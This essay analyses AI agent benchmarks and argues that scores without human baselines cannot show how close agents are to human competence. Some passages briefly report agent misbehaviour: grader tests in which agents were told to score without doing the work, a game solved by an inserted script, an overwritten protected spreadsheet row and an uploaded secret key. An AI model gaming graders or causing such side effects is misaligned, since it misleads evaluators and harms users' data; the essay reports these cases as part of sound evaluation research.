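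Other checks that need no outside participants can be equally useful. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on hard tasks. For *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that missing or invalid work received the minimum score. To see whether the graders could be fooled, they also told agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work. Gill and colleagues debugged the KNOWS graders on their own model documents and on documents made by Comet, an AI browser. An expert who had not written the graders then agreed with 82 of 100 grading decisions. This figure is useful, but it does not show whether the other 18 decisions favoured any particular agent.

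Human attempts also vary in how much they reveal. Those in *APEX-Agents* exposed some minor problems, while those in *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of computer interfaces, revealed no broken tasks.

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that two computer science students worked out the steps for all 369 OSWorld tasks, performed them in the benchmark's virtual machine and received a passing score on each one. This is hard to reconcile with the report of 13 broken Chrome tasks, unless the websites or graders changed between the two checks. The students also worked from the original sources and reference files where these existed, so their success is a check on whether the tasks can be solved.

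Finding grader faults is therefore a modest reason to collect human attempts. They can reveal correct work that the grader rejects, especially in forms its makers had not thought of. But a do-nothing agent or a deliberate attempt to cheat is cheaper and more likely to reveal that the grader passes work it should reject.

### Averaging over several benchmarks

Human scores can affect the order of agents when someone combines benchmarks into one average. Suppose A scores 60% and 20% on two benchmarks, while B scores 50% and 28%. On raw averages, A leads. If people succeed on 90% of the tasks in the first benchmark and 40% in the second, dividing by those rates puts B ahead:

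| | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 60 | 20 | 40.0 |
| B, raw score | 50 | 28 | 39.0 |
| A, as a percentage of the human rate | 66.7 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| B, as a percentage of the human rate | 55.6 | 70.0 | 62.8 |

Dividing by the human rate does not change the agents' order within either benchmark, because both agents' scores are divided by the same number. Across the two benchmarks, the human rates act as weights, so a point on the second now counts 2.25 times as much as a point on the first (90 / 40 = 2.25).

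There is a reasonable case for this, because eight points are a larger share of what people achieve when people reach only 40%. Raw averages also make an arbitrary choice by treating a point as equally valuable on every benchmark. But the result depends on how accurate the human rates are. If participants had been given more time on the second benchmark and had succeeded on 80% of its tasks, the averages would be 45.8 for A and 45.3 for B, and A would lead again. A leads whenever the human rate on that benchmark is above 72%.

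Time limits can change a human rate that much. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, puts human performance close to 100%, because people produced all the reference answers in sessions that typically lasted one to two hours. With a limit of 12 minutes per task, roughly what agents took, human scores ranged from 47.0 down to 1.0. Dividing by 1.0 would give that part of the benchmark about a hundred times the weight it would have with the near-perfect figure. Both human rates are correct for the conditions they describe, so someone has to decide which conditions are relevant.

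The scaling formula matters too. A common one sets a baseline result at 0 and a human reference at 1, then scales each agent's result linearly, which can fall outside that range. Dong and colleagues tried it on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with human results. Contest scores on one problem spanned four orders of magnitude, and 79% of the total came from the top 5% of tasks, so the average mostly reflected a couple of contests. They prefer a logarithmic version with an upper limit, which prevents any single task from dominating.

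Human results can even hide differences between models if they are used as a pass mark. ALE-Bench's own score separates its top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether a model had reached the median human contestant, all ten were tied. Nearly half of the runs had beaten the median, but this measure gave them no extra credit for it.

Benchmark scores can be scaled without recruiting human participants. Cole and colleagues set each OWE-Bench task's starting solution at 0% and an estimated ceiling at 100%, and they warn that the resulting scores "are not percentages of human capability". Some ceilings are exact answers, and others are engineering limits, best known results with a margin added, or targets chosen by the task's author. A generous ceiling on one task and a strict one on another would change how much each task counts. As a partial check, readers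 can compare models on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with 54.6%, scored higher than second-placed GPT-6 Astra on 16 of the 26.

The same problem arises within a single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has more tasks from some software projects than from others. When Huang gave each project equal weight, an agent that had trailed another by 78.8% to 79.2% in raw score moved ahead by 78.0% to 76.8%. The margins of error on both figures were far larger than the gap, so the change in order is little evidence that one agent is better. The comparison used no human data, and such data would not have settled which weighting is right.

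*CogArena* builds human results into its scores more deeply. For each accuracy measure, it takes a normal distribution with the human mean and standard deviation, and scores an agent by the share of that distribution below the agent's result. An agent that matches the human mean gets 0.5. Suppose two agents score 80 and 90 on a measure with a human standard deviation of 10. If the human mean is 70, they receive 0.84 and 0.98. If it is 50, both receive more than 0.998, so their scores barely differ. Because the scores are averaged over many measures, an error in the borrowed human figures could change the agents' ranking. But the ranking of the four models was the same when *CogArena* gave the accuracy scores no weight.

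A team choosing an agent is usually safer looking at each benchmark separately. If it needs a single average, human rates are defensible weights, but the team has to state the conditions behind them and should check the agents' ranking under at least one other set of weights.

### Counting steps as well as successes

Two agents can complete the same number of tasks with very different amounts of work. *OSWorld-Human* uses human results to account for this. For each OSWorld task, its students recorded the fewest actions they thought a person would need. The average ranged from 4.6 actions in GIMP, an image editor, to 13.6 in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program. A second count treats actions as one step if a person could do them in a row without looking at the screen again, such as clicking a cell and typing a formula. By that count, the average for Calc falls to 5.9, and the highest average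 is 8.8, in the email program Thunderbird.

An agent earns nothing for a failed task. For a completed one, it earns the human number of steps divided by its own, so an agent that takes 20 steps where a person needs 10 earns 0.5. The efficiency score is the average over all tasks. The six strongest agents in the comparison, all of which worked from screenshots, look like this:

| Agent | Step limit | Tasks completed | Efficiency, single actions | Efficiency, grouped actions |
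|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 23.7% | 14.3% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.3% | 13.3% | 8.2% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 100 | 26.9% | 12.4% | 7.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 24.6% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

UI-TARS-1.5 completes the most tasks, but Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 has the best efficiency score. The third and fourth agents also swap places, as do the fifth and sixth. Abhyankar and colleagues describe the order of all 16 agents as largely preserved. That is a fair description of how strong agents rank against weak ones, but not of these close pairs.

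The human figures act as weights here, as they do in the averages over benchmarks. A wasted step counts for more on a task that a person finishes in four actions than on one that takes a person forty. That seems sensible, but the weights come from two students' judgement of the shortest route, and ordinary users would often take longer ones. On the simpler tasks in *ComponentBench*, the choice of annotator mattered little. Annotators differed from each other by a factor of about 1.05, while agents differed from the human reference by factors of 1.27 to 3.02.

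A bigger weakness is that the efficiency score counts steps, which can take different amounts of time. On most steps, Agent S2 calls a large model once to plan and again to reflect, and these calls took up 75% to 94% of its running time. UI-TARS-1.5 makes only one model call per step, so it could take more steps than Agent S2 and still finish sooner. The efficiency score alone therefore cannot show which agent would keep a user waiting longer.

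Researchers can compare agents' time and cost without human data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures the speed of computer-use agents and identifies those that no other agent beats on success, time and cost together. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Dong and colleagues found that four agents with statistically tied success rates had median costs per run ranging from $0.44 to $2.47, a 5.5-fold difference. A buyer could choose between the four on price without knowing how long a person would take.

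## What scores without human data say about closeness to human competence

Some benchmark papers assess how close agents are to human competence. In June 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. From results like these, *OSWorld 2.0* concludes in its abstract that agents are "still far from professional-level computer use". That may well be true, but the paper doesn't report how often professionals complete these tasks.

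### Two meanings of "professional-level"

The phrase can refer to the quality of the work. An expense claim is of professional quality if the amounts, codes and attachments are right and an accounts department could pay it. A grader can check this without human data if its checkpoints match what the accounts department needs. By this standard 20.6% is a poor result, because the agent didn't fully complete about four in five workflows as the user had asked.

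The phrase can also refer to the workers, in which case an agent is at a professional level when it succeeds about as often as professionals do. Testing that claim requires knowing the professionals' success rate. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents "remain far from reliable computer use", which is a claim about the work, and the scores support it. The abstract's wording is stronger, because most readers will probably take it as a comparison with people.

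*OSWorld 2.0* gives only estimated times as evidence of human performance. It reports no human success rate in the main results or in the appendices on interviews, evaluation and task length. Two annotators completed every task as a check, but the paper does not state how often their first attempts passed the grader. The practitioners interviewed for the paper described their usual work and did not attempt any tasks.

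*OSWorld 2.0* has no human success rate, so it uses time as a stand-in for difficulty. It reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents: only 11.1% of the "easy" tasks were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. A task counted as easy for people if the annotators expected it to take under 30 minutes, and as easy for agents if their average partial score was above 0.7. The comparison is therefore between people's expected speed and agents' measured success. Many people could still fail a 20-minute task, for example because it involves a fiddly file format.

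The same problem affects the finding that agents fail more on longer tasks. People probably would too, since longer tasks offer more chances to make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of the original OSWorld, so the new tasks are clearly much harder for it. But agents are further behind people on the new tasks only if human success falls less than theirs. The paper has no data on whether it does, though that would be natural to expect.

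### What it proves that someone has solved every task

The best agent on KNOWS was Comet, an AI browser running Claude Opus 4.7. It fully completed 3 of the 110 tasks (2.7%), all of them text documents. It completed none of the 45 spreadsheets or 40 slide decks, and the other six configurations fully completed no tasks. Gill and colleagues make a good case that unsolvable tasks do not explain these failures, because an author had completed every task and the results passed every check.

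This proves that, for each task, a person has made at least one document that satisfies the instruction and passes the grader. Unless the relevant websites have changed since, an agent that fails has failed at a task that can be done.

The document doesn't provide a human success rate, because contributors debugged each grader until it gave the document full marks. If a check wrongly rejected the document, the contributor repaired the check, and nobody recorded a human failure. The human pass rate had to be 100%, however hard the tasks are for people. It shows that the tasks can be passed, but not how often other people would pass them.

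A newcomer would have only the instruction to go on, and nobody would have adjusted the grader to the newcomer's way of working. Even flawless work might fail. KNOWS has about 25 checks per task. If the grader wrongly rejects a share e of correct steps, and these errors are independent, then:

Chance that a flawless document passes = (1 − e)²⁵

If graders wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, 78% of flawless documents would pass. At 2%, 60% would pass, and at 5%, 28% would. The true rate is unknown, because some of the expert's 18 disagreements with the graders could be wrong passes, as could some of the 11 in a second sample of 100, which contained only checks by judging models. Errors probably also cluster in certain tasks, so more flawless documents would pass than the formula predicts. Still, participants in a human baseline could score well below 100% without making any mistakes.

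Grader errors probably don't explain most of Comet's failures, though. Comet passed 64.7% of the checks in an average task, so it failed far more checks than the expert's disagreements could account for. Gill and colleagues also show a slide deck that passed 59% of its checks but was too messy to use. The solvability argument is therefore sound as a defence of the tasks.

The two annotators' attempts in OSWorld 2.0 are somewhat stronger evidence that the tasks can be solved, but they don't guarantee that the grader accepts every correct result. In one task, the agent has to apply for a visa document using a bank certificate that shows too little money. Claude Opus 4.7 detected the shortfall, requested a new certificate from the user, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost points because of a fault in how the grader converted answers to a standard form.

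Such faults may not be rare. OSWorld 2.0 reports a possible mismatch with the environment or the scoring in 43 of the 108 runs by Claude Opus 4.7, based on labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified. The label covers expired sessions and unexpected resets as well as scoring faults, and most of the runs also had ordinary mistakes. But people working in the same environment would run into some of these problems too, which would lower their success rate.

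### How much of human performance 20.6% could be

The missing number can be treated as an unknown. If agents complete a share a of the tasks and people complete a share h, then:

Relative performance = a / h

People cannot complete more than 100% of the tasks, so the agent's performance relative to people is at least as high as its score. For Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the minimum is 20.6%. There is no maximum, because people could score lower than the agent.

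| If people complete | OSWorld 2.0, best agent in June 2026 (20.6%) | KNOWS, best agent (2.7%) | A stronger agent (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of tasks | 21% of human performance | 3% | 40% |
| 90% | 23% | 3% | 44% |
| 61% | 34% | 4% | 66% |
| 30% | 69% | 9% | 133% |
| 20% | 103% | 14% | 200% |

The 61% is the share of human attempts that succeeded on tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The other human rates and the 40% in the last column are illustrative. Epoch AI, a research group, charts binary completion from the benchmark's public leaderboard, and readers can put the newest score into the same formula.

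How much the missing human data matters depends on the score, as the table shows. With KNOWS, agents are far behind people under any plausible assumption. At 20.6%, the agent is probably behind, but it could be at a fifth of human performance or at two thirds. At 40%, the agent could even be ahead, since people might complete only 30% of the tasks. The uncertainty shrinks again as scores approach 100%, because an agent that completes 95% of the tasks can be at most five percentage points behind people.

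Chance adds a smaller uncertainty. The agent's 20.6% score means it completed about 22 of the 108 tasks. If those tasks are a sample of similar work, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 29%. With a human rate of 61%, the agent's rate would be between 23% and 48% of the human rate.

Even careful people could fail many OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Epoch AI explains the low scores on the benchmark by the length of the tasks and the requirement to finish the whole workflow, and both would make it harder for people as well. Shen and colleagues measured a human success rate of 77.3% on tasks that took about three minutes. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take much longer and have about 27 checkpoints each. If a person had a 98.2% chance of meeting each checkpoint, independent of the others, they would complete 61% of such tasks (0.982²⁷ ≈ 0.61). At 95.6%, or roughly one error in twenty checkpoints,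 they would complete only 30%. Human errors probably cluster in certain tasks, so real completion rates would be higher than this for the same number of errors.

By the same arithmetic, a person who completed 20.6% of tasks would meet about 94% of the checkpoints if their slips were spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.8 completes the same share of tasks, but its partial score is only 54.8%, or about 58% of the person's. The person's unfinished work would therefore be much closer to done, a difference that binary completion scores don't show.

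A partial score of 54.8% doesn't show that an agent is about halfway to human performance either, because people scored with the same formula might get 95% or 80%. The score also combines tasks the agent finished with tasks where it got very little right, and it may include credit for work nobody could use, like the slide deck in KNOWS.

### Conclusions that need human data

An agent's score alone cannot show the size of the gap between agents and people. On OSWorld 2.0, the gap would be 79 percentage points if people always succeeded, 40 if they succeeded 61% of the time, and 9 if they succeeded 30% of the time.

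Without human data, a score cannot show whether agents perform as well as people, because the score at which they do so varies between benchmarks. An agent could overtake people at 35% on a benchmark with strict checkpoints and still be behind them at 90% on an easier one. Anyone who waits for a score near 100% before taking an agent's competence seriously might therefore react late.

It is also unclear whether a perfect score is attainable. The solvability checks show that a passing result exists for each task, but not that someone can find it from the instruction alone. If agents level off at 85%, the remaining tasks may be too hard for them, or may have ambiguous instructions and faulty checks that would make people fail too. An agent's harness can also limit what it can do. *OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks as "structurally impossible" for agents that see only occasional screenshots,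 because things on the screen move before the agent can click on them. GPT-5.5 nevertheless completed half of the six tasks with continuously changing screens. In a browser game, it inserted a script that read the pixels and generated the key presses, which is a rather different task from the one a person playing with a keyboard would face.

A score also cannot show which level of expertise an agent has matched. One OSWorld 2.0 task involves rebuilding a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a mechanical design program. An experienced designer, an engineering student and an office worker with a tutorial would presumably have very different success rates, but *OSWorld 2.0* reports none of these rates. It links its tasks to occupations and their total wages, with document preparation (23.8%) and software and databases (17.8%) as the largest shares. These links indicate which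 jobs the tasks resemble, but they don't measure how well people in those jobs would do the tasks.

Finally, nobody can tell from the scores whether agents are faster or cheaper than people at equal quality. For cost, a fair comparison divides total spending by the number of completed tasks. At an illustrative $45 an hour and the estimated median of 1.6 hours, a human attempt costs $72, about the same as one by Claude Opus 4.8:

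| Who attempts the tasks | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $26 | 13.0% | $196 |
| People, if they always succeed | $72 | 100% | $72 |
| People, if they succeed 61% of the time | $72 | 61% | $118 |
| People, if they succeed 30% of the time | $72 | 30% | $240 |

GPT-5.5 would cost less per completed task than people only if people's success rate were below about 37%. The calculation treats failed attempts as worthless and assumes that someone can spot them for free, but checking a long workflow could take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

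The main results in *OSWorld 2.0* list steps and tokens (the units of text a model produces) but not minutes, so they don't show how long the agents took. Equal quality is harder to establish than equal speed, because two results can pass the same checkpoints and still differ in ways the score leaves out. *OSWorld 2.0* reports separate checks for harmful side effects on some tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project along with a secret access key that it should have removed. A person might have made the same mistake, but there are no human runs to compare.

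### Conclusions that do not

An agent's score still supports several useful conclusions without human data:

- Agents are unreliable on these tasks. Someone who gives a similar workflow to Claude Opus 4.8 should expect it to fall short about four times in five, even if a colleague would often fall short too.
- Most failures are not near misses. Together, the binary and partial scores imply that Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the credit on tasks it did not complete, since (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43.
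- Agents can complete some long tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed about four of the 24 tasks with expected times between 90 and 137 minutes. A single success is enough to show that a task is within an agent's reach, at least if it did not take a shortcut.
- Agents improve or they don't. A new model that scores 40% under the same conditions completes about twice as many of these tasks as Claude Opus 4.8 did.
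- An agent's relative performance is at least as high as its score, as long as the grader is sound.

Records of agents' runs can also show what went wrong. In one purchase-order task, for example, a manager changes the budget and the approved supplier while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in the spreadsheet, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval. Developers can work on both problems without knowing how well people would do the same task.

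Descriptions of agents' behaviour can still imply a comparison with people. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents spend less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing mistakes, which it regards as almost nothing. The low figure is a reasonable concern, given how many mistakes the agents left uncorrected. But there is no record of how people divide their time on these tasks, and a person who makes few mistakes might spend even less on repairs.

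### An exam without human candidates

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a more explicit claim about competence. Its benchmark has 1,490 tasks from 55 professional fields, including manufacturing, radiology and animation, and more than 250 experts helped develop it. Sun, Han and colleagues intend it partly as a "competence threshold", where an agent that passes "demonstrates readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work" in the relevant profession.

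In June 2026, the best configuration, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, received full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier and none of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, where no configuration passed more than one. The 24.0% score is 39% of human performance if professionals pass 61% of the tasks, and 80% if they pass 30%.

Most competent people should pass a threshold of competence, and most others should fail it. Sun and colleagues don't report how often either group passes. Experts submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks, and engineers turned these into runnable tasks and tried them out. A committee of experts then checked that the reference results were correct and the tolerances sensible. This process makes impossible tasks less likely. But the grader compares submissions with the experts' own results, so those results would pass almost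 by definition. Sun and colleagues report no case of a professional working from a task's instruction and having the result graded.

Some of the grading rules could fail qualified people. In one task, the agent must turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a music file for 27 instruments. A missing screenshot of the notation software reduces the mark to zero, however good the transcription is. In another, the agent reviews nine chest X-rays on which two readers have marked suspected areas of collapsed lung. It gets full credit only if, for every X-ray, it chooses the reader that a hidden reference supports. Radiologists can disagree about such images, so a competent one might well miss full credit.

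Professional exams usually have a pass mark below 100%, and examiners can check it against real candidates' results. Sun and colleagues count only full credit as a pass. Codex averaged 64.7% on the easiest tier, but without human results there is no way to tell whether a newly qualified professional would do better or worse.

Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the workflows on which most agents pass nothing, so its near-zero pass rates may partly result from how they chose the tasks. A task could be in this tier because it requires rare skill or because its grader rejects good work. The engineers' trial runs and the committee's review reduce the risk of faulty grading, but attempts by professionals would test for it directly.

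GPT-4o sorted one agent's failed runs by cause, with instructions to record a gap in specialist knowledge if an expert would have avoided the mistake. It put about a quarter of the failures in this category. No experts had attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so that share reflects GPT-4o's untested predictions of what experts would do.

The experts' "days or weeks" are also a poor basis for claims about speed. That time covers their original projects, which may have included work that the benchmark supplies as input files. One configuration with GPT-5.5 averaged about 20 minutes per task, but it passed only 23.0% of the tasks.

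If an agent passes nearly every task, the lack of human data will matter much less for comparing success rates, because professionals could be only slightly ahead. It would then be fair to say that the agent can produce this kind of work to the required standard. Whether it is ready for the profession would also depend on skills the benchmark doesn't test, such as working out what a client needs before anyone has written the instructions.

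## The case for substitutes: estimated times, expert references and blind comparison

Most people who read a benchmark result do not need an exact human success rate. A manager wants to know whether an agent's work would be good enough to use and whether it would save time. A forecaster may only need to know roughly how long the tasks take people. Information that is easier to collect can help both of them. Someone who knows the work can estimate how long it takes, an expert can supply a finished example, and other experts can say which of two documents they would rather receive.

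Some of these substitutes may be better than a success rate. A slide deck can pass most of a grader's checks and still be too messy to use, but an expert would see that at once. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a similar case for trying agents on one's own work, which it calls "an underrated way of tracking AI's potential impacts in actual jobs".

Without human data, a score does not show whether agents perform as well as people, how large any gap is, whether a perfect score is attainable, which level of expertise agents have matched, or whether they are faster or cheaper at equal quality. A useful substitute has to answer at least one of these questions.

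### How accurate experts' time estimates are

*APEX-Agents* allows a rare check on estimated times. For each of its 480 tasks, an expert estimated how long a professional would need. The estimates averaged 1.36 hours in investment banking, 1.69 in consulting and 2.40 in law. Other experts then carried out 96 of the tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks.

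*APEX-Agents* reports this as an over-estimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the difference between 1.70 and 1.37 hours is 0.33 hours, or 24% of the true time. The published figure probably comes from using the average estimate for all 480 tasks, 1.82 hours, which is exactly 0.45 hours more than 1.37. The correct figure is 24%, because the 1.37 hours covers only the 96 tasks.

An error of that size is harmless for many purposes. Suppose every estimate is too long by the same factor k. An agent's time horizon is then too long by k as well, but the growth from one model to the next is unaffected, because k cancels. Only the date at which agents reach a given horizon changes:

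Shift in date = doubling time × log₂(k)

If the horizon doubled every six months (an illustrative rate), estimates that were 24% too long would make the date about two months too early.

The average is less informative about individual tasks. Two tasks with estimates of 1.7 hours could take 0.7 and 2.04 hours, and the average would still be 1.37. The first estimate would be more than twice the true time, and the second would be too short. Lawyers and consultants often have to budget or bill their hours, so they may be better at estimating time than most people. Nobody can calculate the equivalent error for OSWorld 2.0, because its annotators gave ranges and recorded no times.

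Estimated time is also a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent in *APEX-Agents* in January 2026, passed 25.9% of the law tasks but 19.3% of the consulting tasks, which were estimated to take much less time.

The account of the 96 attempts gives times and the share of tasks with problems, but no human pass rate, so the quality of the work done in 1.37 hours is unknown. If some experts hurried and missed a requirement, work that passes takes longer than 1.37 hours, and the original estimates were more accurate than they look. Readers also cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Flash's overall score of 24.0% should be compared with a human rate of 60% or 95%.

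*APEX-Agents* could have reported a pass rate for the experts with very little extra grading. The experts had already done the work, and the rubrics had about four criteria per task. The judging model agreed with human labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria, and it was used to grade 30,720 agent runs. Grading 96 pieces of expert work as well would have added 0.3% to that total.

Estimated times can therefore serve as the human figures in a speed or cost comparison, with an error that seems tolerable on average. They can't show that the quality is equal, and they don't change the other four conclusions.

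### Times from edit logs

The times in KNOWS, the benchmark of office documents, come from the edit histories of its model documents. Gill and colleagues treated any gap of more than an hour between edits as the end of a session and added up the main contributor's sessions.

Small differences in someone's day can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a contributor edits for 30 minutes, takes a 50-minute lunch and edits for another 20 minutes. The method counts one 100-minute session, twice the real working time. If lunch lasts 65 minutes, the method counts two sessions totaling 50 minutes, which is correct.

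Reading before the first edit causes the opposite error. Every KNOWS task requires at least five pieces of information from at least two websites, and a careful person might search for half an hour before typing anything. The log omits that half hour and any help from other contributors, but it includes a search of the same length between two edits and time spent debugging the grader.

Some of these errors lengthen the time and others shorten it, so the total could be too high or too low. Gill and colleagues give the typical task as "over 2 hours" in the main text but 3 hours in their cost estimate. Their log is not obviously more accurate than a lawyer's guess. They could check how much the one-hour rule matters by recalculating the times with limits of 10 and 30 minutes, without any new human work. In future, contributors could use a timer.

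Edit logs, like estimated times, supply the human side of a speed or cost comparison. Someone corrected the logged work until it passed, so it meets a set standard, but the logged time includes those corrections.

### An expert's finished work as the reference

Many benchmarks already have a finished example of each task. For *APEX-Agents*, experts wrote a reference answer for every task and graded it by hand against the rubric. Once the benchmark was final, the judging model graded all 480 reference answers correctly.

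This partly shows that a perfect score is attainable, because the grader accepts at least one answer to every task. As with the model documents in KNOWS, it does not give a human success rate, because the experts wrote the rubrics themselves.

Experts had checked their own answers against the rubrics, and each task had gone through several rounds of review, but the 96 attempts from scratch by newcomers still exposed minor problems in 10% of the tasks. Expert references can miss such problems because an author who knows what an instruction is supposed to mean can easily overlook its ambiguity.

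### Blind comparison with a professional's work

A benchmark can also compare an expert's finished work directly with an agent's, as OpenAI's GDPval does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives a sample task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. The request comes with a price spreadsheet, and the quote has to meet World Health Organization standards that the worker is expected to find online.

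Each task includes the professional's own finished work. For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. They could consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and the experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", which does not follow from 47.6% unless they counted differently.

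Ties are important here. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the 47.6% as how often the AI did better than an expert, but it includes the cases where the two were equally good. Ties also change what counts as parity. If two equally good professionals tie in a share t of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so:

Wins or ties at parity = t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

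A model at parity wins as often as it loses, so its combined rate of wins and ties is 55% when 10% of comparisons are ties and 60% when 20% are. With either share of ties, a model whose combined rate is 50% loses more often than it wins.

A pass rate and a win rate can differ widely for the same work. If an agent's reports always meet the requirements but a professional's are always better written, the agent has a pass rate of 100% and a win rate of zero. If both produce unusable reports but the agent's are always slightly less bad, it has a pass rate of zero and a win rate of 100%. The win rate compares an agent's work with a professional's, which a pass rate for agents alone cannot do, but it doesn't measure how often either is good enough. It also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Gemini and Grok, for example, often promised a file and then failed to provide it.

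### Which professional, and which judges

The competing work comes from one professional, who also wrote the task. Patwardhan and colleagues call it a human expert baseline, but the stricter definition of a baseline excludes participants who wrote the tasks. The task writer knows the background to the request and probably did the original work for a real employer. Another professional with only the request and the files might do worse.

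Having a second professional do each task would show how much this matters. If that person's work won or tied in only 40% of comparisons with the author's, a model at 47.6% would be ahead of a typical professional working under the same conditions. If it won or tied in 55%, the model would be behind. The headline comparison does not include a second professional, so it can show that a model's work is close to one expert's, but not how close experts are to each other.

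The judges also make errors. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the verdicts were coin tosses and there were no ties, a model that should win 80% of the time would appear to win 74% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74). The same noise hardly changes a win rate that is already near 50%.

Systematic bias could distort the win rate more. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised AI work would lower the win rate if they distrusted such work and raise it if they were impressed.

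Blind comparison also takes a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three samples from each model on each task and had three people grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which suggests about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or somewhat less if experts ranked several pieces of work together. The tasks take professionals an estimated 7 hours on average, so a second professional could have attempted all 220 in about 1,540 hours. Using fewer samples and graders would reduce the grading time, but experts would still have to grade the work of every new model.

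OpenAI therefore also offers an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than human graders agreed with each other. But the automated grader is itself a model judging work by models, and average agreement doesn't rule out a preference for one kind of author.

### The latest GDPval results

Models have improved since the first results. In a later update from OpenAI, several won or tied more than 50% of comparisons, and the best won or tied about 74%. At that level, counting ties separately would probably not change the conclusion. Even if 20% of comparisons were ties, the best model would win 54% and lose 26%. There is strong evidence that models can match an experienced professional's finished work on short, precisely described office tasks of this kind.

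Comparisons with people have become harder to find for the newest models. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Results exist for GDPval-AA, an adaptation by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, models attempt the 220 public tasks with web access and a command line, and blind pairwise comparisons determine their ratings. The ratings are in Elo points, a scale from chess on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

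In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version of this test. On the usual Elo scale:

Expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(45/400)) ≈ 0.44

Experts or judges would be expected to prefer GPT-6 Astra's work about 44% of the time. One possible reason is that it did less work on each task, taking 24 turns against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But a 45-point difference between two models does not show how either compares with a professional. The tasks are the same as in GDPval, but the result lacks the human comparison that made GDPval informative.

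A high win rate also applies only to the kind of task in the benchmark. GDPval gives models the full context in a single request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they provided less. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real paid projects from freelance platforms. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025 and still under 5% by mid-2026. Because these projects differ from GDPval's tasks in many ways, we can't attribute the gap in results to scoring alone. Still, the low completion rates are a good reason not to read 74% as the share of professional work that agents can do.

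### How estimated times enter speed and cost ratios

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models did GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. The simplest way to calculate such a ratio is to divide the human's time by the model's running time. By that measure, a hundredfold advantage on a 7-hour task means the model takes about four minutes.

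The human times are estimated by the experts themselves rather than measured. They also affect the cost comparison, because Patwardhan and colleagues value each task at its average estimated time multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. If experts overstated their times by 24%, as in *APEX-Agents*, the speed and cost ratios would both be 24% too high, and a hundredfold advantage would shrink to 81-fold. Using the median wage probably makes the cost ratio too low, since professionals with 14 years' experience tend to earn more than the median.

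Neither error matters as much as the human work that the simple ratio leaves out. Someone has to review the model's output and redo it if it is not usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also analyse a more realistic procedure, in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the task personally if the model doesn't produce anything satisfactory. With a single try:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

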